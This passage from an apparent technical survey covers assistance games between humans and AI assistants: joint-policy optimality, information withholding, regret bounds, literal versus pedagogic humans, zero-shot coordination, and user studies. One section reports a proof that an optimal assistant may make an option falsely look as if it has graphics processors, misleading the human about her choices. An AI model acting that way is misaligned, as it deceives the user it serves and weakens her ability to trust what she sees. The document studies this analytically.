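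Whether the shortened list contains less information depends on whether the human knows the assistant's policy. If she does, the list shows her exactly which available versions are compatible, which the full list would not. Otherwise, she can't tell whether a missing version is incompatible or doesn't exist. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids it. In their proof, an assistant whose policy withholds information can switch to a more informative one with the same effects. The human can then ignore the extra detail, perhaps by adding noise to what she sees, and act exactly as before. This loses no reward, but it assumes that she adjusts her policy to match.

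If the assistant has no private information, it never needs to interfere, even at the level of single actions. In one example, the assistant can install CUDA with or without logging, and the installation works half the time. Running an experiment gives a reward of 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it is not. Without a log, the human should not run the experiment and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns logging on.

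### Optimal plans that no person would follow

The optimal human policy can also be implausible. Emmons and colleagues describe a human choosing between two computers on a cluster. She cares a lot about whether a computer has graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about which company made them. The assistant will later choose a computer for her, so it needs to know her strong preference, but today both computers have ordinary processors, made by different companies.

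Suppose getting her favourite company today is worth 1 and getting the right type of computer later is worth 10. If she picks the company she likes, the assistant learns nothing about her stronger preference, which is for the type of computer, and the expected total is 1 + 5 = 6. Under an optimal policy, she could pick the first computer if she prefers graphics processors and the second if she does not. The assistant then knows which type she wants, and the expected total is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. But she would have to choose today's computer according to a preference that neither option satisfies, and she and the assistant would need to agree on the code beforehand.

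The pair can also get 10.5 if the assistant makes one of today's computers look as if it had graphics processors. The human then reveals her strong preference by choosing as she normally would. Emmons and colleagues prove that in every optimal pair for games of this kind, either the human gives up immediate reward to communicate or the assistant interferes with what she sees. An assistant designed for a person who won't learn the code may therefore have a reason to mislead her about her options, even though they share the same goal.

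Human error can be a further reason to withhold information, even when neither side knows anything that the other doesn't. In one example, a user must choose between two settings for a command. The right one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the wrong one is worth 0. The full manual gives both values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting. Suppose the user follows the Boltzmann model with $\kappa=1$. With the manual, she chooses correctly 73 per cent of the time when the right setting is worth 1 and almost always when it is worth 7, for an average of about 3.86. With the summary, she expects the right setting to be worth 4, so she chooses it 98 per cent of the time, for an average of about 3.93. The summary's advantage depends on the assumption that people make fewer mistakes when they think more is at stake.

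### Agreeing on a plan and training the human

The simplest reply to these difficulties is that the players can agree on a plan beforehand. The theorem allows this because the coordinator's strategy is fixed before the human learns $\theta$. In the office-supplies game, the human could be told in one sentence to make two of the item they prefer, or one of each if they are nearly indifferent.

Larger games need much longer instructions. The cooking task with two recipes has 27 world states. The robot may be unsure of the recipe or certain of either one, which gives four combinations of a belief and a recipe the human could want under that belief. A full table for the human could therefore have 27 × 4 = 108 entries. With ten recipes, there are 5,120 such combinations and 138,240 entries. Many of these situations never come up, and a good plan may have a simple description, but the reduction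 does not guarantee one.

A designer could instead consider only plans that come naturally to people. Emmons and colleagues propose two conditions. The human takes her observations at face value, and she picks whatever is immediately best for her when her action cannot affect the world state. They prove that if both players can also send each other unlimited messages without penalty, then in some optimal pair of plans the human meets both conditions and the assistant does not interfere. She can then state her preference instead of encoding it in her choice of computer. The proof assumes that messages carry no penalty and that the recipient understands them, and Emmons and colleagues expect both assumptions to fail at times in practice.

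In some games a convention can also come from the task itself, as in Lazarski and Fisac's method for tasks in which each goal has its own distinguishing action.

Another reply is to train the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the centralized solution could help people become better teachers, and they expect experienced users to adapt their demonstrations to the robot anyway. How much training could help varies widely by game. In the office-supplies game, a literal human already gets 69.00 of a possible 69.27. In the two-step game, a literal human always works, because signalling brings her no direct reward, so the pair gets 12 of a possible 21.5. Training also has to match the robot. A person who has learned to signal for A would do very badly with a robot that expects the signal for B.

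### Learning a joint policy through repeated play

If the two players meet many times, they might learn to coordinate without agreeing on anything first. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that they can in a repeated one-round game. In each of $T$ rounds, the human sees her current goal $\theta_t$ and acts, the assistant sees her action and replies, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The goal can change from round to round, but the sequence of goals is fixed before play begins.

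Unlike the robot in the 2016 game, the assistant observes the reward, but it learns only how well its actual reply worked. The human knows her goal and the reward function, so she can calculate what every other pair of actions would have earned. The assistant doesn't need a prior over her goals or a model of her behaviour.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by *regret*, here the gap between what the players earn and a fixed share of what the best single pair of policies would have earned over the same goals:

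$$\Big(1-\frac1e\Big)\max_{\pi^H,\pi^R}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi^H,\pi^R;\theta_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward they receive in round $t$. The factor in front is the 63 per cent limit on efficient algorithms described earlier.

The human's algorithm simulates a planner who controls both players. The planner computes a pair of policies from the goals so far, and the human plays her half. She can't directly tell the assistant its half, so the assistant runs a separate learning procedure for each action she might take. Each procedure tries out replies and shifts towards those that have recently earned high rewards. The assistant can find its half if the planner doesn't change the pair too often. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the total regret is at most the planner's own regret, plus the assistant's regret from following a target policy that changes over time, plus a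 small term for the chance that the planner changes the pair more often than expected. They then build a planner whose number of changes grows only in proportion to $\sqrt T$, up to a logarithmic factor.

The resulting regret grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$. Cutting that shortfall to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies, the human can use it to tell the assistant each new policy. The regret then grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, the best possible rate, and the same tenfold reduction takes only about 100 times as many rounds. It is not known whether players can reach this rate without prior agreement.

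Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the shortfall eventually vanishes, but their guarantees are of little use over the number of rounds that a person might actually play. If each player has three actions and the unspecified constants in the bounds are 1, the first bound guarantees an average shortfall below 0.1 only after about $10^{14}$ rounds, and the second only after about two billion. Real learning could be far faster, since these are worst-case bounds and the paper notes that their dependence on the number of actions may be loose.

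The 63 per cent share is also a modest target in some games. In the office-supplies game, it is about 43.8, less than the 51.5 the pair would get if the robot ignored the human. That game is small enough for the simulated planner to compare all 27 robot policies directly and aim for the full optimum.

The theorem requires goals to be fixed in advance, and its guarantee can fail without this. Suppose there are three goals and two signals, and the team scores 1 in each round in which the assistant names the right goal. Two signals can identify only two goals, so the best fixed pair of policies leaves out the rarest goal and is right in at least two-thirds of the rounds. If an opponent instead chooses each goal after seeing all earlier rounds, the players average at most 1/2, however long they play. Because they choose their policies separately, there is always a goal that the assistant will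 name correctly with probability at most 1/2, and the opponent can choose such a goal every round. An average of 1/2 is still more than 63 per cent of two-thirds, but with five goals and four signals the same argument rules out even the 63 per cent guarantee. People whose wants change in response to what the assistant does may therefore fall outside the theorem.

The largest remaining assumption is about the human. The assistant can use any algorithm that is good enough at following a moving target, but the proof requires the human to solve an optimization problem in every round and reuse the same random numbers so that her choices stay stable. Although she no longer has to know the assistant's convention, the theorem gives no guarantee for a person who learns in some other way. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also leave open the case in which the assistant has private information.

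## Experiments in which the human departs from the prescribed rule

A robot that follows its half of the coordinator's plan may misinterpret the actions of a person who departs from her half. The resulting loss in performance depends on how she departs from the plan, which researchers can vary freely in a simulation.

### Simulated cooks who do not teach

Malik and colleagues paired mismatched players in their cooking game, with three ingredients and four recipes. The simulated human was either pedagogic, following the policy from the solved game, or literal. In each case she either always took her best action or made noisy choices under the Boltzmann model. They trained four robots, one for each of these humans, and tried every pairing. The table gives the share of trials in which the pair made the right meal:

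| Actual human | Robot expects pedagogic | Robot expects pedagogic, noisy | Robot expects literal | Robot expects literal, noisy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pedagogic** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| **Pedagogic, noisy** | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| **Literal** | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| **Literal, noisy** | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

The human's behaviour affected the results far more than the robot's assumption about it. Three of the four robots averaged about 0.76 across all humans. The fourth, which expected a literal and noisy human, did clearly worse, perhaps because it treated informative actions as possible mistakes. The robot that expected a literal, error-free human succeeded every time with a pedagogic one, so it could benefit from teaching it did not expect.

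Small differences within a row mean little. The robot that expected teaching scored 0.74 with the literal human, while the robot trained for that human scored 0.70. A true best response to the literal human would score at least as high as any other policy, so the gap must come from chance or an inexact solution.

Noise lowered performance by about 3 percentage points with the pedagogic human and about 29 with the literal human. Under the Boltzmann model, the reason may be that a pedagogic human's action values take the robot's reply into account, so she gives misleading actions a low value and rarely takes them by mistake. A literal human gives the same value to an ingredient that identifies her recipe and one that suits several.

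In a larger test, Malik and colleagues gave the pedagogic and literal humans ten variations each. Some made Boltzmann choices with $\kappa$ at 1 or 5, others acted at random 1 or 10 per cent of the time, and half had a habit of waiting, with an extra reward of 0.25 each time they waited. The pedagogic humans again did better. But all the pedagogic humans took their teaching policy from the solved game, so neither test included a human who taught with a code the robot did not know.

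### Which mismatch costs more

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse to mistake a literal person for a pedagogic one or the reverse. In their example, a robot watches someone walk and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal person chooses between them at random, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

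A *literal robot* assumes that the person is literal, and a pragmatic robot assumes that she is pedagogic. Suppose grass is forbidden with probability 0.2 and each robot guesses whichever answer it finds more likely. After seeing someone on the pavement, the pragmatic robot is certain that grass is forbidden. The literal robot gives this a probability of only 1/3 and guesses that grass is allowed. Their chances of guessing correctly are:

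| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedagogic human** | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| **Literal human** | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in this order, with ties possible, in every shared-payoff game. Let $H_0$ be the literal human and $R_0$ the robot's best response to her. Let $H_1$ be a human who does at least as well with $R_0$ as $H_0$ does, and $R_1$ the best response to $H_1$. If $U$ is the expected payoff, three inequalities follow:

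- $U(H_1,R_1)\ge U(H_1,R_0)$, because $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$;
- $U(H_1,R_0)\ge U(H_0,R_0)$, because $H_1$ does no worse with $R_0$ than $H_0$ does;
- $U(H_0,R_0)\ge U(H_0,R_1)$, because $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$.

A pragmatic robot with a literal human therefore never performs better than a literal robot with a pedagogic human. This holds even if the human is not perfectly rational, as long as the robot's responses are exact.

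The second inequality can fail for the human policy that a coordinator prescribes. In the earlier example with two computers, the best plan has the human use today's choice of computer as a code for the type she will want later. A literal assistant would interpret her choice as a preference for one company and learn nothing about the type, so the pair would get 0.5 + 5 = 5.5, less than the 6 that a literal human gets. Milli and Dragan's pedagogic human would not use this code, because she adapts her teaching to a literal robot.

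The literal robot is safer in that its worst result is better. In the grass example, its lowest probability of being right is 0.8, against 0.6 for the pragmatic robot. If a share $q$ of people teach, the pragmatic robot is right with probability $0.6+0.4q$, so it does better on average when more than half of them teach. If grass is forbidden with probability 0.1 instead, the pragmatic robot does better only when more than about 78 per cent of people teach. When grass is forbidden with probability above one third, the two robots always make the same guess.

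### What a literal robot cannot be told

The literal robot in the table scores 0.8 with both humans because it never guesses that grass is forbidden. If its prior probability for "forbidden" is $b$, then after seeing someone on the pavement its belief is

$$\frac{b\times 1}{b\times 1+(1-b)\times\tfrac12}=\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

This stays below one half whenever $b$ is below one third. A person who wants to keep the robot off the grass cannot convince it with any single walk.

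Lazarski and Fisac derive this limit for their block-building task. There, a side block fits both target shapes and a top block fits only the second, so a side block conveys the first shape only as well as the pavement conveys "forbidden". More generally, suppose an action is one of $k$ equally good choices for a literal human with one goal and one of $m$ for a literal human with a rival goal. The robot's belief in the first goal after that action is at most

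$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b+k\,(1-b)},$$

even if the robot assumes that she never makes a mistake. This exceeds one half only if $b$ is above $k/(k+m)$. If $k=m$, the action conveys nothing.

The limit applies to one action at a time. In the grass example, each further walk on the pavement doubles the odds that grass is forbidden, so a belief that starts at 0.2 rises to 1/3, then 1/2, then 2/3, which would be enough to persuade the robot. The person in the block task cannot persuade the robot through repeated actions, because the robot's next block completes the shape.

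Lazarski and Fisac respond to the worry that pragmatic robots depend too much on correct assumptions about people. They argue that these robots react more to what a person does, and so give her more control, whether or not the assumptions are accurate. Their block task supports part of this. With a prior of 0.2 for the first shape, the pairs' success rates are the same as in the grass table. A person who understands the pragmatic robot can get it to build either shape, whereas the literal robot always builds the second. But a literal person who wants the second shape may start with a side block, and the pragmatic robot will then build the first shape instead. The extra control raises the average result only if enough people know how to use it.

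### One round of best responses

Lazarski and Fisac's theorem gives conditions under which the one-round procedure described earlier finds an optimal joint plan. Let $V^O(s;\theta)$ be the most the team could earn from state $s$ if the robot knew the goal $\theta$. The theorem has two conditions:

- No action that is best for the human under one goal is also best under another.
- After any of these best actions, the team can still earn $V^O(s;\theta)$.

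The resulting pair of policies is optimal for the whole game in the limit where neither player makes mistakes. The human's action reveals her goal, so the team earns $V^O$ whatever that goal is, and no pair of policies can earn more.

In the block task, each correctly placed block earns 1 and each wrong one costs 1. Let the prior for the first shape be 0.2, and let the simulated literal robot make Boltzmann choices with $\kappa=1$. After a side block, it adds another side block, which the first shape needs, with probability 0.34. After a top block, it correctly adds a side block with probability 0.88. The human's expected rewards are:

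| Shape she wants | She adds a side block | She adds a top block |
|---|---|---|
| **First (two side blocks)** | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| **Second (one side, one top)** | 1.32 | 1.76 |

She should therefore add a side block for the first shape and a top block for the second. A robot that assumes she follows this rule without error becomes certain of the first shape as soon as she adds a side block.

If the robot allows for mistakes, it needs to assume a fairly accurate human. With $\kappa=1$ for her as well, its belief in the first shape after a side block is only 0.31, slightly below the literal robot's limit of 1/3. The belief rises to 0.53 with $\kappa=3$ and 0.95 with $\kappa=10$. With a low prior, she has to be much more accurate. At a prior of 0.01, her two options for the second shape differ in value by less than 0.02, and the robot's belief passes one half only when $\kappa$ is about 270,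 which would require her to notice such small differences almost without fail.

Lazarski and Fisac's own tests are calculations of this kind, with no human participants. In their plots, the pragmatic robot's belief approaches certainty as the assumed human becomes more rational, while the literal robot's belief levels off at $2b/(1+b)$. Their claim that a person can correct the pragmatic robot from any starting belief holds only in the limit of perfect rationality.

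### Partners trained apart

A partner can also depart from the plan by following a different one that is just as good. Research on *zero-shot coordination* tests this by training several teams of software agents separately, then pairing members of different teams without joint practice. The *self-play* score measures how well agents do with their training partners, and the *cross-play* score measures how well they do with agents from other teams. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) note in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that standard learning methods had earned high self-play scores in the card game Hanabi but did very poorly in cross-play, even between runs of the same program.

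In 2020, Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy called Other-Play, which uses a problem's symmetries. These are relabellings that leave the problem unchanged, such as swapping the left and right doors in the rescue task. During training, Other-Play relabels each agent's world at random and independently. Two rescuers who always go left score 0 together, but under random relabelling they enter different doors half the time and, with a penalty of −20 for splitting up, average −10. The rule "follow your signal" is unaffected by relabelling and scores −0.4, so Other-Play selects it. Rescuers who use this rule lose 0.4 with a familiar partner but avoid a much larger average loss with a stranger.

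Other-Play requires the designer to know the symmetries in advance, and Forkel and colleagues point out that several incompatible solutions may remain even then. They study giving agents a bonus for acting randomly during training instead. In their example, two agents each choose one of three actions. They earn 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1 if either chooses the third. Against a partner who picks at random, each of the first two actions earns 1/3 on average, and the third earns 1. Agents kept random enough during training therefore settle on the third action in every run.

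Forkel and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus leads an idealized version of the learning process to the same joint policy from any starting point, and that this policy respects every symmetry. In Hanabi, a standard algorithm with an unusually large bonus achieved close to perfect cross-play between separate runs, outperforming earlier specialized methods. But in Yokai, a newer cooperative game, a bonus large enough to make all runs agree made the agents play extremely badly.

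Agents from different runs of one program still vary less than agents from programs written by different people. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested Other-Play in Yokai with 22 versions of the training code, which differed in details such as network design and learning-rate schedule. They trained eight agents with each version and kept the 11 versions whose agents played well enough with their own partners. Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 in cross-play, against 4.89 for agents from the same version, which is well within the margin of error. This is encouraging, but one team wrote all the versions, and a real partner might play like the agents from one of the 11 discarded versions.

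In some games, avoiding arbitrary conventions leaves the agents with nothing to coordinate on. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, designed such a game, in which two agents must privately pick the same card out of five. Ordinary training produced rules such as "always pick green". Agents using these rules always matched their teammates but matched strangers only one time in five, the rate expected by chance. Other-Play prevents agents from learning such rules, and its agents matched only at chance even within a team. The high-randomness method did no better than chance with strangers.

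Their own method, MATE, shows each agent which part of the scene its partner's network attended to a moment earlier, and trains it to attend to the objects its partner will look at next. The agents have seven steps before the final choice in which their attention can converge on one card. They matched 87 per cent of the time within a team and 82 per cent with strangers. When Benintendi and colleagues removed Other-Play, the view of the partner's attention, or the training on objects, cross-play fell back to chance.

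In coordinator terms, MATE enlarges the common information, because one step later each agent learns what the other attended to. The coordinator can then use this information to choose between cards that looked equally good at the start. MATE also had the highest cross-play scores in a foraging game and in a kitchen game where only one agent knows the recipe. Its lead in the kitchen game was small, at 132 points against 125 for the high-randomness method, whose standard error was 14.

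Separately trained agents can thus avoid many clashes if their designers agree on the training method. People have not had this training, and Benintendi and colleagues leave open whether people could read or use the attention signal.

### A pilot study with twelve people

Malik and colleagues tested whether people would teach a robot trained to expect teaching. Twelve people aged 18 to 25, ten of them men and ten with a technical background, played the cooking game on a computer. Each played with a robot that expected teaching and one that expected a literal human, in varying order, with one game per robot for each number of recipes from two to five. The experimenters told participants which robot was a "student" expecting to be taught and which was an "observer".

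Across all games, the difference in success between the robots was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). The robot that expected teaching did clearly better with five recipes and about the same with fewer. Ten participants preferred it and nine found it easier to work with. Malik and colleagues call the study "very preliminary", although they also claim strong evidence in their appendix that robots trained this way work better in practice.

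The five-recipe result comes from 24 games, with each person playing once with each robot. The labels may have affected the ratings, since people could expect more from a "student". They may have affected play less, because many participants reported behaving in much the same way with both robots. One said she always tried to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible.

The game also made teaching unusually easy. It lasted two steps and the robot moved first in each, so only the person's first action could inform it. The robot's belief was still the prior when she took that action, so she never had to work out how her earlier actions had changed it. A good result in this game therefore cannot show that people could follow the coordinator's plan in a longer one.

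### Demonstrations from sixty people

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected in 2016 from sixty online participants. Each participant moved across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points per step, which gives eight possible reward functions. Participants earned two cents per point. In one condition, only their own points counted. In the other, they also earned the points of a learner who would see their demonstration before crossing a different grid. Participants in this second condition were more likely to visit several safe colours and loop over safe tiles repeatedly.

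A literal and a pragmatic robot then tried to infer the reward function from each demonstration. The pragmatic robot assumed that people balance their own points against increasing a literal observer's belief in the true reward function. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot with literal people did significantly worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching. When people were teaching, the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot, though not significantly. The pragmatic robot had done better with simulated teachers who followed its model exactly.

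One explanation is that some people in the teaching condition did not teach. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of people in that condition, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of people in the other. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70 per cent taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent and the literal robot's hardly changed. People also differed in how consistently they taught. A model in which each person mixes literal and pedagogic actions fitted far better than either pure model, even when only 1 per cent of the actions were of one kind.

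These differences do not explain the whole result, because at 90 per cent the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people must also depart from the model in other ways, and that the literal robot performs better when they do. They suggest making robots easier to teach instead of giving them more complex assumptions about teachers.

A more accurate model of people did not help either. When the pragmatic robot used the better-fitting mixture, its guesses did not improve. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that predicting actions and inferring goals are different tasks. There are two goals and three kinds of demonstration:

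| | First kind | Second kind | Third kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demonstrations for goal 1** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Demonstrations for goal 2** | 0 | 2 | 4 |

One model matches these proportions exactly. Another swaps the probabilities for goal 2, so that the second kind of demonstration has a probability of 2/3 and the third 1/3. The nine demonstrations together are a quarter as likely under the second model. Only the second kind leaves the robot uncertain, since each of the other two identifies a goal. If the robot considers both goals equally likely beforehand, then after a demonstration of the second kind the accurate model gives goal 2 a probability of 1/2, and the inaccurate one gives it 2/3. Goal 2 is correct for two of the three demonstrations of this kind. If the robot drew each answer from its belief, it would therefore be more likely to get all nine goals right with the inaccurate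 model (0.148) than with the accurate one (0.125).

The example depends on the robot having the wrong prior, since goal 2 is twice as common as goal 1 in these data. With the correct prior, the accurate model would do just as well. Therefore, even when a detailed theory of teaching describes people well, a robot that relies on it can lose accuracy because of errors in other parts of its model.

### An assistant fitted to people

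The AssistanceZero assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues, which helps people build houses in Minecraft, responds to a fixed model of human players instead of prescribing a rule for them. To choose that model, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of them with an experienced player helping. Models trained only to maximize reward predicted these people badly. If the reported scores use natural logarithms, the better of two such models assigned people's moves in the assisted sessions a typical probability of about 0.15 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent for a model that combined imitation with planning. They trained the assistant with the combined model because it predicted people better and built at close to human speed.

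Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with people. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate human helpers, and with an expert human helper. Participants rated the assistants from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Average helpfulness | 90% confidence interval |
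|---|---|---|
| **Trained to imitate human helpers** | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| **AssistanceZero** | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| **Expert human** | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when they worked alone (one-sided test, *p* < 0.05). They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and a participant broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

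The study shows that an assistant can help people who have learned no special code, as long as its model of them is good enough. It does not test the coordinator's solution, because neither the people nor the assistant followed a jointly optimal plan. It cannot show how much the pair would have gained if the participants had learned such a plan, or how much they would have lost if the assistant had expected them to follow one they did not know. The gap between AssistanceZero and the expert does not measure either effect, because the expert may have been a better builder or a better judge of what people wanted.

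Laidlaw and colleagues found that a model with access to the history predicted people's actions better than one that used only the current state and goal. This would be expected if people took the assistant's belief into account by remembering what they had already shown it. But the history also reveals a player's skill and habits, which Laidlaw and colleagues mention as a possible reason for the improvement. People can also correct a wall without knowing what the assistant believes, because the mistake is visible.

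A direct test would put people in situations that look the same but in which the robot has learned different things. The earlier signalling game would work, because the human is sometimes too busy to signal at the first step. At the second step, someone who tracks the robot's belief should signal only if she couldn't before. The pilot study, the grid demonstrations and the Minecraft study do not make this comparison.
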